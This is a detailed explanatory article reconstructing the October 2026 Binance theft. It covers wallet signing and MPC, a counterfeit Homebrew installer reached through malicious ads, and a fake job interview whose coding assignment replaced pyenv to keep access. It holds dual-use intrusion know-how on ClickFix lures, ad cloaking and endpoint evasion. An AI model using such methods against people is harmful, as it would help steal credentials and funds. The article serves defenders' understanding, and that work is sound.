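# How a fake job interview and a malicious download led to the October 2026 Binance theft

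## What Binance disclosed and how an exchange guards its wallets

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It was the largest theft of digital assets on record. Almost everything the public knows about events inside the company comes from the account Binance published on 3 November. According to that account, the attackers spent months taking over engineers' work computers, used stolen credentials to run their own program on Binance's servers, and so obtained valid signatures on transfers to addresses they controlled. Nothing published so far suggests that they broke the cryptography that protects the coins. The FBI blames a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denies it.

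### How an exchange pays withdrawals

An exchange holds coins for its customers. A customer's balance is an entry in the company's own database, like a balance at a bank, while the coins are at addresses the company controls on various blockchains. A blockchain is a public ledger of transfers, and many independent computers keep copies of it. When a customer requests a withdrawal, the exchange's software checks the balance, applies its limits and risk rules, writes a transfer from a company address to the customer's address, signs it and sends it to the network.

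The attackers emptied Binance's hot wallets, which are connected to the internet so that software can pay withdrawals automatically. An exchange has to keep some of its coins in hot wallets because customers expect their money within minutes, at any hour. Cold storage keeps the keys on equipment with no network connection, which puts them out of reach of a thief inside the office network but also of the system that pays withdrawals. Fortune (2026) describes a small consumer version, the Coldcard, which keeps Bitcoin keys offline for long-term holders. Cold storage can fail too. A software update in 2021 weakened the way the Coldcard generated its recovery phrases.

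A wallet holds keys, not coins. A private key is a very large secret number, *d*. Anyone who has *d* can compute the matching public key, *P*, which determines the wallet's address. No existing computer can work backwards from *P* to *d*. To spend coins, the wallet software combines *d* with the exact content of the transfer, *m* (the recipient, the amount and so on), to produce a signature, *s*. Every computer on the network can then test *s* against *P* and *m* without learning *d*. The test fails if anyone has changed even one digit of the amount.

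The network's signature check shows only that someone used the right key for a transfer, not that a customer requested it or that anyone at the exchange approved it. The exchange cannot reverse a transfer once the network has accepted it, although the issuers of certain tokens can freeze them wherever they are. The exchange's own systems must therefore determine which transfers are legitimate before signing them. A thief can either steal the key or get the system that holds it to sign a fraudulent transfer.

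Multiparty computation (MPC) is a defence against theft of the key. In its simplest form it splits *d* into random-looking shares,

*d* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ (modulo a large fixed number),

and puts each share on a separate machine. To sign, the machines exchange messages under a fixed protocol and jointly produce an ordinary signature *s*. At no point does any of them assemble *d*. An intruder who breaks into one machine finds a number that carries no information about the key. Many operators use a threshold version in which, say, any two machines out of three can sign. A single breakdown then does not halt withdrawals, though an intruder needs only two machines instead of three.

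MPC offers much less protection against a false instruction. If a request arrives through the usual channel and looks like an ordinary withdrawal, each machine contributes its part and the resulting signature is valid, so an exchange can lose billions without any key being stolen. An operator can have every machine compare the request with withdrawal records, limits or a list of approved addresses, but then the protection comes from those checks, not from splitting the key.

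Certain engineers are worth months of an attacker's effort because of the access their jobs require. At Binance, an internal wallet-signing service produces the signatures that authorise transfers, and other programs inside the company send it requests. DevOps engineers install, update and restart such programs on the company's servers. The software typically runs in containers, which are packaged programs that the servers keep isolated from one another. An engineer can start a new container by presenting a deployment token, a stored credential that the servers accept as proof of authority. The engineer may never see a private key, but a thief who copies the token can start a container running their own code. If the signing service trusts requests from that container, the thief can get transfers signed without having the key.

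A person familiar with the hack told Reuters that only a limited number of Binance's engineers have direct access to wallets, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). Restricting access leaves fewer computers to defend, but it also means attackers can focus on a few engineers if they can find out who they are.

### The three engineers

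Binance referred to the employees by letter instead of by name. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, reproduces these letters and the dates. Engineer A is on the Wallet DevOps team and deploys wallet software. Engineer B is the software engineer whom the attackers put through a fake recruitment process. Engineer C writes wallet software, and the attackers launched the theft from C's computer.

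| Date (2026) | Step, according to Binance |
|---|---|
| June | Engineer A installs a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing developer software on Apple computers. |
| September | Engineer B runs a malicious coding assignment, part of a fake job interview, on a work computer. |
| 20 October | The attackers use B's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of A's and C's computers. |
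| 29 October | Working from C's computer with credentials stolen from A, the attackers deploy a container and start the transfers. |

Engineer A appears in three of the four rows. Binance noticed the June infection, replaced the engineer's computer and changed the related credentials. If it changed all of them, as it maintains, then the attackers used newer credentials on 29 October, which they took after getting into the replacement computer. On this account, the June infection gave them knowledge of Engineer A's role and the roles of colleagues on the wallet team. That infection is the earliest step Binance has found, and Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews* describes it as the first *known* compromise, so an earlier one is possible.

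Press summaries sometimes disagree on the sequence. 财新网's *币安：一场假面试引发的63亿美元加密货币劫案* (2026), from the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin, puts the fake interview four months before the theft and treats it as the start of the affair. Muncaster and Reuters both place the interview in September; the tampered download was the event that occurred four months before the theft. Some Chinese reports also date the theft to 30 October because the first coins left shortly after four in the morning Beijing time.

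### How the account changed

Binance gave three versions of its explanation in five days. The first, *Security Incident Update*, came within hours and is time-stamped 02:23 on 30 October. In it, Binance wrote that the incident "may involve a compromised DevOps engineer's laptop" and suggested that an attacker had used the laptop to gain access to a service container and submit unauthorised withdrawals. The company said it had found no evidence that any private key had leaked. It promised a detailed technical post-mortem after it had completed the investigation and verified the facts.

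Binance expanded its single-laptop account the same day, writing in a later post that the attack was complex and that it had "uncovered additional points of breach", which it did not identify. *바이낸스 63억 달러 해킹, 노트북이 전부 아니었다…“추가 침투 지점” 확인됐다* (채, 2026), on the Korean site Wikitree, reported both statements and a correction from Richard Teng, Binance's co-chief executive. Teng wrote that the attackers had used more than one engineer's access, that no single click had let them in, and that the investigation had not assigned responsibility to any individual. On 31 October, IT之家 still gave one engineer's laptop as the source of the theft in the headline of *币安63亿美元被盗，源头竟是一台工程师笔记本* (2026), although the article quoted Teng's correction.

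By that point outsiders understood how the attack ended far better than how it began. The transfers were on public ledgers, and 채 could already describe, from the work of the blockchain security firms Blockaid and TRM Labs, the mechanism that had emptied Binance's main Ethereum wallet. But nobody outside the company could establish how the attackers had acquired the authority to use that mechanism. A New York Times reconstruction, which appeared in Chinese on 3 November as FintecDaily's *币安63亿美元黑客攻击事件始末* (2026), describes analysts in New York watching the money leave in real time and a crisis call with a hundred video windows, but it does not establish how the attackers got in.

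Binance gave the missing details that same day in a long report on the social network X, posted at 22:33 Beijing time (14:33 UTC), according to 财新网. "It was not a single isolated breach or a simple phishing incident," the company wrote (quoted in Muncaster and Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*). It now described a campaign in several stages against several engineers, with methods that included fake recruitment interviews, malicious downloads, a compromised internal AI tool and an "advanced transaction-authorisation method". That last phrase refers to EIP-7702, an Ethereum feature that lets an ordinary account hand control of its behaviour to contract code.

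The first version was more incomplete than wrong. A DevOps engineer's computer and a container did play a part, but the attackers reached that computer through a colleague's, launched the theft from a third machine, and had been preparing since June. The later account does not support the impression left on 30 October that one careless employee had cost Binance $6.3 billion.

### What kind of evidence this is

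Binance's report of 3 November describes the company's own failure and was written while the investigation was still going on. Reuters calls it an initial report, and Binance qualified its account with the words "our current investigation indicates". Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's coverage, describes it as the most detailed account up to that date. Binance has the computers and server logs, and no outsider could have written the report without them.

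Binance also had a reason to emphasise the attackers' skill, because customers had withdrawn billions in the days after the theft and it is easier to tell them about a formidable attacker than about lax security. Its use of the word "sophisticated" therefore deserves some caution. The report's admissions of failure are easier to believe. Binance conceded that its endpoint security, the software that watches work computers for malware, missed the infection of Engineer B's machine, and that it lost time during the theft because it had to invent procedures for revoking the attackers' authorisations. Even a candid investigator may be working from an incomplete record, because, as Greig relates, the attackers removed traces of the initial compromise.

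Binance announced in November that it had hired a security company to validate its findings. On 24 November, *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reported that the exchange had engaged three firms, Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains, to review its security procedures. Corroborating the chain in the table above would require confirming who clicked on what in June, which is a different job from reviewing procedures. A final version of the report does not appear to have followed by the end of November. Binance started to reopen withdrawals in stages on 1 November, and on 27 November *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* (Cabral, 2026) reported the end of the freeze.

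### Why the totals differ

Published figures for the theft range from $6.3 billion to $6.4 billion. Binance first estimated the loss at "around $6.3B". On 31 October, according to 东方财富网's *币安63亿美元被盗细节披露* (2026), the company still put it at about $6.3 billion but had set aside more than $6.34 billion of its own funds to cover it. The report of 3 November gives the total as $6.34 billion. TRM Labs separately traced about $6.36 billion across ten blockchains using the public ledgers. Rounded to one decimal place, Binance's total is $6.3 billion and TRM's is $6.4 billion, which is the figure in the summary of Muncaster's article.

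Prices alone could account for the remaining $20 million gap between Binance's count and TRM's, because each dollar total depends on when the stolen coins were valued. The attackers took 18,270 bitcoin, which 채 values at about $1.47 billion, implying a price a little above $80,000 each. Claims Journal reports that Bitcoin fell to nearly $76,000 after the theft. At that price the same coins come to about $1.39 billion, a difference of some $80 million, or four times the gap between Binance and TRM. Roughly half of the loot was in stablecoins, tokens that their issuers peg to the dollar, so price changes mainly affect the other half.

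All these totals measure what left Binance's wallets, which is more than the thieves could use. Binance says token issuers and other companies froze about $2.85 billion of it. Two days after the theft, TRM estimated that the attackers still controlled about $2.4 billion in assets that nobody could easily freeze, according to IT之家.

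## The tampered software download in June

Binance (2026) describes the June compromise in three sentences of its 3 November report. Engineer A wanted to install "a popular AI coding tool", used a search engine, and downloaded a tampered installation of Homebrew. The security team noticed an anomaly, replaced the computer and changed "all related credentials", but the intruder still learned about A's role and colleagues. Binance does not name the AI tool, the search engine or the malware, and dates the compromise only to June.

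Many press accounts add that Engineer A clicked on an advertisement, which Binance's three sentences don't mention. The claim comes from an unnamed person familiar with the incident. According to The Straits Times, this person told Reuters that the attackers had placed the malicious version in an advertisement so that it appeared above the real one. Muncaster presents the advertisement as fact, as does AAPL Ch.'s *Binance、約1兆円相当の暗号資産が流出した問題に関し、検索エンジンに表示されたWebサイトから改ざんされたHomebrewをインストールした事が始まりだったと発表。* (2026), from a Japanese site about Apple products.

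Binance's report gives the claim some support. It links the words "tampered Homebrew installation" to *Malicious Ad for Homebrew Leads to MacSync Stealer* (Duncan, 2026), a note from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks new attacks. A malicious advertisement was therefore likely involved, though Binance has not confirmed it. Duncan published the note on 1 May, a month or more before the compromise, and does not mention Binance, so the note shows how such an attack works but not what Engineer A saw.

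Binance also calls the June step a "supply chain attack", which usually means tampering with a genuine product or its distribution channel. Nobody has reported a breach of Homebrew itself, and Duncan's example was a counterfeit page. If Engineer A came across a similar page, the genuine Homebrew remained safe for anyone who went directly to its website.

### How a counterfeit installer takes over a Mac

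Homebrew is a package manager, a program that installs and updates other programs. When a developer types "brew install" and a program's name, Homebrew downloads that program and any others it needs to run. Many AI coding tools work inside Terminal, the Mac's window for typed commands, and their makers offer Homebrew as one way to install them. Apple does not supply Homebrew, so a developer with a new Mac has to install it first. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* recommends package managers, including Homebrew, over instructions found on web pages. Engineer A may have been following this sensible advice and run into trouble while getting Homebrew itself.

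To install the genuine program, a developer copies one line from Homebrew's website and pastes it into Terminal. The line downloads a script and runs it immediately, and few people read the script first. A counterfeit page only has to replace that line with a malicious one. Security researchers call this trick ClickFix. According to Zscaler's *ClaudeFix*, it first appeared in 2024, and victims paste and run a command that they believe will fix a problem or install something. A request to paste a command should usually arouse suspicion, but this is the normal way to install Homebrew.

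Duncan followed one of these pages from beginning to end. An advertisement seen on 30 April led to a fake Homebrew page with a 225-byte script to copy. When pasted into Terminal, the script downloaded a second script, which unpacked a third. One window then prompted the user for the Mac's password, and another for permission to let Terminal control Finder, the Mac's file manager. The malware, MacSync Stealer, compressed the data it collected into a single file and sent it to a command-and-control server, which the attackers use to direct infected computers and receive stolen data.

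A pasted command runs with the same rights as the person who pasted it, so the script can read nearly everything that person can. With the person's password, it can also open the Keychain, where macOS stores saved passwords, and, on an administrator's account, make changes to the system. Homebrew's genuine installer also prompts for the password in the Terminal window when someone first runs it, so a developer who had installed Homebrew before would have expected the prompt. AAPL Ch. nevertheless treats the prompt as a sign of the counterfeit and assumes that Engineer A saw one.

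Apple's built-in protections are limited against this kind of download. Gatekeeper, which checks downloaded programs before they open, relies on markings attached to the file. ThreatRoundup's *Fake Claude Code and Homebrew Ads Hand Mac Developers a Malware Command* (2026) describes an attack, examined by the security company Cato Networks, in which the script removed those markings before running its program. Since version 26.4, macOS can also block a suspicious paste into Terminal and show a warning. According to AAPL Ch., though, the warning is for people who rarely use Terminal or have no developer tools installed, which does not describe a DevOps engineer.

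Microsoft's *Hunting MacSync Stealer infrastructure through behavioral pivots* (2026) lists what this malware copies:

- Keychain contents, browser passwords and the cookies that keep a user logged in;
- SSH keys, which open remote servers, and credentials for Amazon's cloud;
- configuration files for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many servers;
- notes, browsing history, and documents from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders.

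Browser passwords would be the most valuable data to steal from most people's Macs, but a DevOps engineer's Kubernetes files could be worth more because they often hold credentials for starting containers. If MacSync or similar malware infected Engineer A's computer, the June intruder may have briefly held the same kind of access used to launch the theft in October. But Engineer A could have downloaded different malware. Duncan warned a reader who had run a fake Homebrew installer that pages offering such installers also spread other programs, including SHub Stealer, which installs itself so that it keeps running on the Mac.

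### How the false page gets above the real one

A page normally rises in a search engine's results because other sites link to it and people find it useful, which can take years. An advertiser can pay to appear above those pages the same day. The advertiser chooses which search phrases bring up the advertisement, so it reaches people when they want to install something.

To prevent impersonation, Google requires the web address displayed in an advertisement to have the same domain as the page it leads to. CPO Magazine quotes Jérôme Segura of the security company Malwarebytes as calling this rule "very easy to get around". One way is to publish the false page on a respectable domain. The page Duncan found was on Google Sites, a free service that gives anyone a page at a google.com address. Ullrich (2026), also of the Internet Storm Center, thought this probably explained the attack's success,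 since a paid Google advertisement led to a page that Google hosted.

Attackers can also exploit the tracking links that advertisers use to count clicks. The advertisement displays the address of its supposed destination, but the browser contacts the tracking link first. Kroll's *Threat Actors use Google Ads to Deploy VIDAR Stealer* describes how an advertisement could use this method to display the genuine address of the image editor GIMP while sending the visitor to a malicious page. A fake Homebrew advertisement in January 2025 also displayed Homebrew's real address. Google removed it, but SecurityWeek could not establish how the attackers had deceived the programs Google uses to inspect pages.

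Cloaking is a likely answer in many such cases. The attackers' server shows a harmless page to visitors who look like inspectors and the malicious page to everyone else. *1Campaign* (Kelley, 2026) describes a ready-made service that does this, gets advertisements through Google's screening and keeps security researchers away from the page. Other attackers apparently rely on another business's reputation. The Google advertisements that Cato Networks studied ran under the identities of real businesses unrelated to software, including a nutrition company, and one advertisement for a fake coding tool still contained some text about health products. ThreatRoundup notes that Cato suspects the advertiser accounts were stolen but can't prove it.

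On the day of Binance's report, Homebrew's creator, Max Howell, wrote in a post quoted by AAPL Ch. that "Google is responsible for the Binance hack." He added that Google could easily have recognised such pages as malware. The repeated campaigns support his general complaint about Google, but his claim about Binance goes too far because neither Binance nor Reuters's source has named the search engine.

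### Campaigns that imitated Homebrew and AI coding tools

Attackers had been using Homebrew as bait for well over a year before June 2026. In January 2025 the researcher Ryan Chenkie exposed Google ads for a fake Homebrew site that delivered Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Its makers rent it out for $1,000 a month, according to Doyle (2025). CyberMaterial's *Google Ads Used To Push Fake Software* (2025) reported another such campaign that October, with fake sites for Homebrew, the remote-access service LogMeIn and the financial charting platform TradingView.

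AI coding tools also became popular bait in 2026. By March, the security company Bitdefender had found sponsored search results for Anthropic's Claude Code that led to malicious installers (IT Brief New Zealand, *Fake Claude AI ads spread malware to target developers*, 2026). *Fake Codex Download Uses Google Sites to Deliver macOS Malware* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that attackers used OpenAI's Codex in the same way in August. TechRadar's *Some Mac users think they're installing OpenAI Codex* adds that they used stolen Google Ads accounts and that the malware was again Atomic Stealer. Less than three weeks before the Binance theft, *Fake Claude Code Installers Spread Through Google Ads* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) described new advertisements aimed at company-owned Macs.

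Trend Micro provides the best figures for scale. It followed one operation from 8 April to 14 June 2026 that imitated Claude, Codex, the code editor Cursor and several other products, used 106 web addresses and delivered MacSync. Two thirds of the traffic came from the Asia-Pacific region, with far more from Taiwan than from any other country. Trend Micro reports more than 2,000 victims, but its counts for the operation's six phases measure traffic to the pages and add up to 2,530 hits. The counts do not show how many visitors pasted the command, so the true number of infections may be much lower.

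None of these researchers ties a campaign to Binance. The campaign Trend Micro reported overlaps in time with the June compromise, but its last phase, from 21 May, sent people to shared conversations on Anthropic's claude.ai site, with instructions supposedly written by Apple's support staff or another support team. Zscaler found attacks of the same kind, which Cyber Security News dates to 12–19 June and links to 22 Google advertising campaigns. Duncan's page resembles a tampered Homebrew more closely than either set of attacks does. Binance links to that page but has not said whether it deceived Engineer A or is only similar to the one that did.

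### What a new computer and new passwords could not undo

The response in June dealt with the infected machine and the secrets stored on it. Replacing the computer gets rid of malware that might survive a clean-up. Changing a credential makes the stolen copy useless, because the server stops accepting the old password, key or token.

Changing a stolen credential works only if it happens before the thief uses it. Microsoft describes MacSync as built to collect and upload data quickly, and Binance does not report how much time passed between the download and the discovery. The change must also cover everything the thief took, which is hard to establish afterwards because MacSync deletes its temporary files when it finishes. An investigator may therefore have to assume that it copied every secret on the computer. Stolen cookies can let a thief into an account without the password, and on some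 services they keep working after the user changes it. Binance has not disclosed whether "all related credentials" included open sessions.

Even if Binance had replaced every credential, the intruder would have kept what they had learned. Before June, an outsider who wanted Binance's coins had to work out which of its many employees could reach the systems that move them. Afterwards, according to Binance, the intruder knew that Engineer A was one of those employees and who some of the others were. That knowledge stays useful as long as those people keep the same jobs. The documents, notes and browsing history on a work computer could also reveal details such as the names of internal systems, but Binance acknowledges only that the breach exposed roles and colleagues.

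A company can make that information less useful by warning the people concerned, monitoring their computers more closely or limiting what any one of them can do alone. Binance's account of the June incident mentions none of these measures. On 20 October the attackers compromised Engineer A again, this time on the replacement computer.

A new computer and new credentials are a reasonable response to an ordinary infection with this type of malware, which affects Macs in all sorts of organisations. But this infection was not ordinary, whoever was behind it, because the computer was used by someone who deploys wallet software. The security team also had many other alarms to deal with, so it is easy to judge too harshly in hindsight. Binance says it detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026, and Michael Barnhart of the cybersecurity firm DTEX told Reuters that the company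 was "just getting barraged".

### Were the June and September intruders the same people?

Binance treats the events of June and September as parts of one campaign. It lists both under the heading "Attack Preparation" and calls the June intruder "the hacker". Its statement of 30 October did not mention the June events, so Binance made the connection publicly only after the theft.

The best argument for that connection is that the intruder in June learned about Engineer A and A's colleagues on the wallet team, and the attackers in October went after Engineer A and another engineer who wrote wallet software. Binance also lists malware disguised as popular developer tools among the methods in its 57 suspected North Korean cases, but it does not make clear whether the June infection is one of them.

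Both points have other explanations. The attackers did not need the June information to find Engineer B, whose profile on a job-hunting site mentioned working at Binance. Once they controlled B's computer, they could have learned about the wallet team from inside the company. A counterfeit Homebrew does not point to any particular group either, because anyone can rent malware like Atomic Stealer for $1,000 a month. The Center for Internet Security's *MacSync Stealer Campaign Impacting U.S. SLTT macOS Users* calls a MacSync operation that reached American state and local governments "opportunistic", meaning that its operators did not target particular victims. The version Trend Micro analysed stopped running if it found a Russian keyboard layout, a precaution more typical of criminals in the former Soviet Union than of North Korean state hackers. A North Korean group could still have rented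 the malware, or bought the stolen data from the criminals who ran it.

There are at least three possibilities: the group that later robbed Binance may have tampered with the download in June, it may have acquired the results from someone else, or the June infection may have had nothing to do with the theft. Binance's version is plausible, and coincidence is less likely because the people exposed in June match those attacked in October, but Binance's version is still an inference. A server address or a piece of code common to both intrusions would be much stronger evidence. Binance may have such evidence, since it is withholding some technical details to keep other attackers from using them, but it has not published any.

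## The fake recruitment process and the coding assignment

The September approach to Engineer B took far more work per victim than the June download. A counterfeit page can trap any visitor without its operators speaking to anyone, but here the attackers picked out one engineer and held at least two interviews before sending anything malicious.

### From the first message to the download

Someone posing as a "project director" first contacted Engineer B on a genuine job-hunting platform. Binance executives told reporters that the platform was LinkedIn, according to *North Korea used LinkedIn, fake job interviews to trick Binance engineer* (Roberts, 2026). *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the director's company did not exist and that Engineer B was looking for a new job at the time.

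On a job platform, it is normal for a stranger to write with an offer. The attackers had also seen from B's profile that B worked at Binance, so they could expect B to have a Binance computer. They did not need someone who handled wallets, because they could start from any computer inside the company. Binance describes B only as a software engineer, and the attackers later went through B's computer to reach the wallet team.

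People looking for another job usually keep it from their employer. This helps an attacker, because candidates are reluctant to ask the colleagues and security staff who might recognise the fraud.

A fictitious human resources representative held the first interview. No one has reported anything malicious happening during it. The interviewer shared a social media account containing personal photos and videos, which Binance says was meant to build trust. A fraudster can fake such an account by copying someone else's pictures or generating images, or can take over an abandoned account that already has a long history. Even a genuine account does not show that its owner works for the company.

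The extra interview also removed a common warning sign, a coding test that arrives before any introductory call. codedge's *How to compromise your system with a job interview* (2026) advises developers to be suspicious of such tests and describes one that a friend of the blog's author received after only a couple of LinkedIn messages. Engineer B had an introductory call, so that advice would not have helped.

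The second interview took place on what Binance calls "a popular social chat app". LinkedIn can remove a fake account and warn the people it has contacted, but it cannot see the conversation once it moves to another app. Constantin also reports a video call with the company's supposed chief executive. Such a call suggests that an offer is close, and few candidates would want to question a reasonable request from someone who might soon employ them.

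Near the end of the second interview, the interviewer told Engineer B to download an "assignment". By itself this was the least unusual part of the process, since employers often set programming tasks and candidates expect to run code written by strangers. Setting the task during a call may also have helped the attackers. With an interviewer waiting, a candidate has less chance to look through the code or ask a friend about it than if the task had come by email. The interviewer can also help if the setup fails.

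The attackers would have gained much less if Engineer B had not downloaded the assignment onto a work computer. From a personal computer they could have stolen B's own passwords and perhaps some that B used for work, but they would not have had a machine that Binance's internal systems recognised. Binance's report, as quoted by Muncaster, says ambiguously that B "was instructed to download" the assignment "onto his work computer". Either the interviewer asked B to use the work computer, which would have been a strange request, or the interviewer asked only for the download and B was already using the work computer for the call. The second possibility requires no special trick. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that nobody should be surprised when employees attend interviews on company time.

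### How many interviews, and what was the download?

Published accounts differ on the number of interview rounds. The passage Muncaster quotes describes two interviews, with the assignment near the end of the second. The summary in *The Take-Home Test That Runs on Your Work Laptop*, by StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for developers' computers, matches this. Constantin describes "several rounds", including the call with the supposed chief executive, whom Muncaster's article does not mention. Roberts mentions a series of interviews without giving a number.

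These versions are consistent if the supposed chief executive conducted the second interview using the chat app's video function. "Several" would then loosely describe the two interviews and the earlier exchange with the project director. The shorter accounts may also omit another round. The difference matters little for understanding the compromise, since all the accounts put the download after the attackers had spent time winning B's confidence.

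Binance and Roberts call the download an assignment, and Constantin calls it a coding test. Both terms mean the same thing here. Engineer A was searching for an AI coding tool in June, but this download was not a coding assistant.

### Why setting up a project means running its author's code

The assignment was a repository, a folder that holds a project's code and usually the history of its changes. Binance says the malicious code in it "executed during the setup process", so Engineer B did not have to begin the task for the infection to succeed.

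A typical software project relies on dozens or hundreds of packages, which are pieces of code that other people have written and published, and it includes a list of the ones it needs. A developer first runs a setup command, which makes a package manager read the list and download the packages. In many systems, the package manager also runs preparation steps specified in the project or its packages. These steps have legitimate uses, such as converting a package into a form that suits the computer, generating files, or checking what else is installed.

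A preparation step is a program, and the package manager runs it with the developer's own rights because it cannot detect whether the author meant harm. A developer who installs the code before reading it has therefore already run part of it.

The setup command for a coding assignment can be a genuine one that developers use every day, because the danger is in the project it processes. On the fake Homebrew pages that researchers found, the command the victim pastes is itself malicious. Training people to distrust commands copied from web pages does not prepare them for a malicious project that runs through a genuine command.

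Attackers can hide the malicious code in several places, including the project's own files. A recruiter for a supposed cryptocurrency start-up sent the developer Roman Imankulov a repository and asked him to look at some outdated packages in it. *A backdoor in a LinkedIn job offer* (Imankulov, 2026) describes a file of about 250 lines in the project, disguised as a set of tests, that would fetch further code from a server and run whatever the server returned. The project loaded this file at start-up, even if nobody ran the tests. The task was well chosen, since the natural way to investigate a problem with packages is to install them.

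Attackers can also hide malicious code in packages the project uses, so the project itself looks clean. The Hacker News' *13 Malicious NuGet Packages Turn Fake .NET Job Assessments Into Malware Delivery* (2026) describes fake job tests for Windows developers that used such packages. The malicious code ran through the build tool, the program that turns source code into a working application, so a developer could trigger it just by building the project.

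Attackers can also infect a developer's machine through the code editor. Some editors store settings with a project, and those settings can include tasks that run automatically. Trend Micro describes an operation in which infections began with a fake interview and spread further through settings for Visual Studio Code, a popular editor. When developers shared their code, the settings went with it. Once the attackers had remote access to a victim's machine, they also inserted hidden code into the victim's own repositories and rewrote the change history to conceal it.

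Binance's description is closest to the first of these methods because it places the malicious code in the repository. However, it does not rule out a malicious package that the repository used as a dependency.

Reading the project before running it is sensible but harder than it sounds. Fireblocks (2026), which makes systems for storing and transferring cryptocurrency, examined a fake assignment from people impersonating its recruiters. The project was a cryptocurrency poker platform with a user interface, server software and blockchain code, and it resembled a design that the impostors had sent beforehand. A candidate who opened it would have seen thousands of lines of working code. Fireblocks linked the operation to an earlier one that impersonated another firm, the Multibank Group, and used a similar poker platform.

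The security company Elastic found the same approach in a set of fake programming challenges. One contained a working online shop that the attackers had copied from a public template. They had inserted short pieces of malicious code at several points, given the variables harmless names, and hidden more material in image files.

Imankulov avoided infection by never installing the project on a computer that held anything important. Sensing that something was wrong, Imankulov rented a temporary server, copied the repository to it and had an AI agent examine the code with permission to read files but not to run anything. The agent found the disguised test file almost immediately. The check was quick, but it depended on Imankulov being suspicious, and Engineer B had less reason to be suspicious after a series of friendly interviews.

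### The replaced copy of pyenv

The code in the assignment had to run only once to make a change that could last. According to StepSecurity's summary of the Binance report, the malicious code replaced a program called pyenv with a copy that ran the attackers' commands and connected to their server.

Pyenv is a free tool that selects the right version of the programming language Python for each project, since different projects often need different versions. It is usually set up so that typing "python" first starts pyenv, which then starts the appropriate version. A developer may therefore run pyenv many times a day without typing its name.

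That makes pyenv a good program to replace. If the attackers had left a new program on the computer, they would have needed a way to start it after each restart, and security software monitors the usual places where programs register to start automatically. Replacing pyenv avoided this problem because the engineer ran the false copy during normal work. Deleting the assignment would not have removed the infection. The false copy presumably still did pyenv's ordinary job, since B would have investigated if Python had stopped working.

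StepSecurity says the replaced program was in the folder where Homebrew keeps its software on newer Macs. Homebrew assigns that folder to the user who installed it, so a program running with that user's rights can change the files there without an administrator's password. macOS guards Apple's own system programs much more strictly. The location does not connect the September infection to the tampered Homebrew of June. Engineer B could have had genuine copies of Homebrew and pyenv until the assignment ran, and nothing suggests that anyone altered the version of pyenv that other developers download.

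The connection to the attackers' server gave them continuing control. A company's firewall normally blocks outside attempts to connect to a work computer, but it has to let the computer open its own connections so that the user can load web pages. Malware exploits this by contacting the command-and-control server itself and collecting instructions. The operators can then see whose computer they have reached before deciding what to do.

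The attackers evidently kept this access for between 20 and 49 days before using it, since Binance dates the interview only to September and the next step to 20 October. It is not clear from the published descriptions whether they relied on the false pyenv throughout or also installed something else.

Binance's endpoint security did not detect any of this. Such software generally looks for malware by comparing files with a catalogue of known malicious programs and by watching for suspicious behaviour, such as a program reading stored passwords it has no need for. Obfuscation, which means rewriting code so that its purpose is hard to recognise, mainly defeats the first method. Taking a trusted tool's name and place on the disk helps malware evade the second, because a developer's computer regularly runs scripts, starts other programs and contacts unfamiliar servers. If the software raised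 an alarm each time, people would soon ignore it. Binance counts the pyenv replacement among the malware's evasion techniques, and Reguly told Muncaster that developers' computers are among the hardest to lock down without disrupting their users' work.

### What "zero-day malware" can mean

Binance called the program that infected Engineer B's computer "zero-day malware". The phrase combines two ideas, and readers could easily infer more from it than the evidence supports.

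Strictly, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the product's maker knows about it, so the maker has had zero days to prepare a fix. A zero-day in macOS might let a malicious web page take over a Mac without any help from the user. Such flaws are rare and valuable, and a company attacked through one can fairly argue that no fix was available to install.

The steps Binance describes would not have required a flaw of that kind. The attackers persuaded Engineer B to download a project and set it up. The setup process ran the project's code, as it does for every project, and that code changed a file that the engineer's account probably had permission to change. Each program involved could have worked as its makers intended. The attackers may still have used a hidden flaw at a later stage, but no one can assess that unless Binance identifies the product and the flaw.

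Security companies also use "zero-day" more loosely, for malware so new that detection tools have no record of it. Binance almost certainly meant this, since it used the phrase when explaining why its endpoint tools had missed the infection. The claim is believable in this sense, but it is weak evidence of the attackers' skill, because a criminal can disguise an old program so that it matches nothing in the tools' records.

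Elastic lists seven archives of fake programming challenges, all built on the same method, that no antivirus vendor flagged when Elastic was writing. By the loose definition, all seven contained zero-day malware. It is therefore fairly ordinary for a fake assignment to pass an antivirus scan, and Binance's use of the phrase does not by itself show that its attackers had exceptional tools.

The comparison is limited because a scan of an archive tests what the files look like before anyone runs them, while endpoint security on a working computer can also react to what a program does. If the program on Engineer B's computer ran commands from an outside server for weeks without triggering a behavioural alarm, it evaded more than the archives in Elastic's list had to. How much more depends on how Binance had configured its security tools. Outsiders could partly settle the question by examining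 a sample to see whether the malware was new or a disguised member of a known family.

### AccuraSoftHire, a fake employer that researchers took apart

Outsiders don't know the name of the company that pretended to recruit Engineer B, and they know little else about it. They know much more about AccuraSoftHire, a similar fake technology employer that the software security company JFrog exposed in November 2026. Its operators used job tests to infect developers' computers. StepSecurity reports that JFrog found no link between AccuraSoftHire and the Binance intrusion, but the case shows in detail how attackers build a fake employer and deliver malware through it.

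AccuraSoftHire's careers site had pages about the company and its leadership, and visitors who logged in could browse twelve remote jobs. In *Il colloquio di lavoro che installa PolinRider*, Fadda (2026) summarises JFrog's findings about the people behind these pages. Three recruiters had LinkedIn profiles with identity-verification badges. They joined LinkedIn about a month apart, the first just after the company's web address was registered. The company's stated location varied from page to page between Tonopah in Arizona, Oregon, Georgia and Kyiv.

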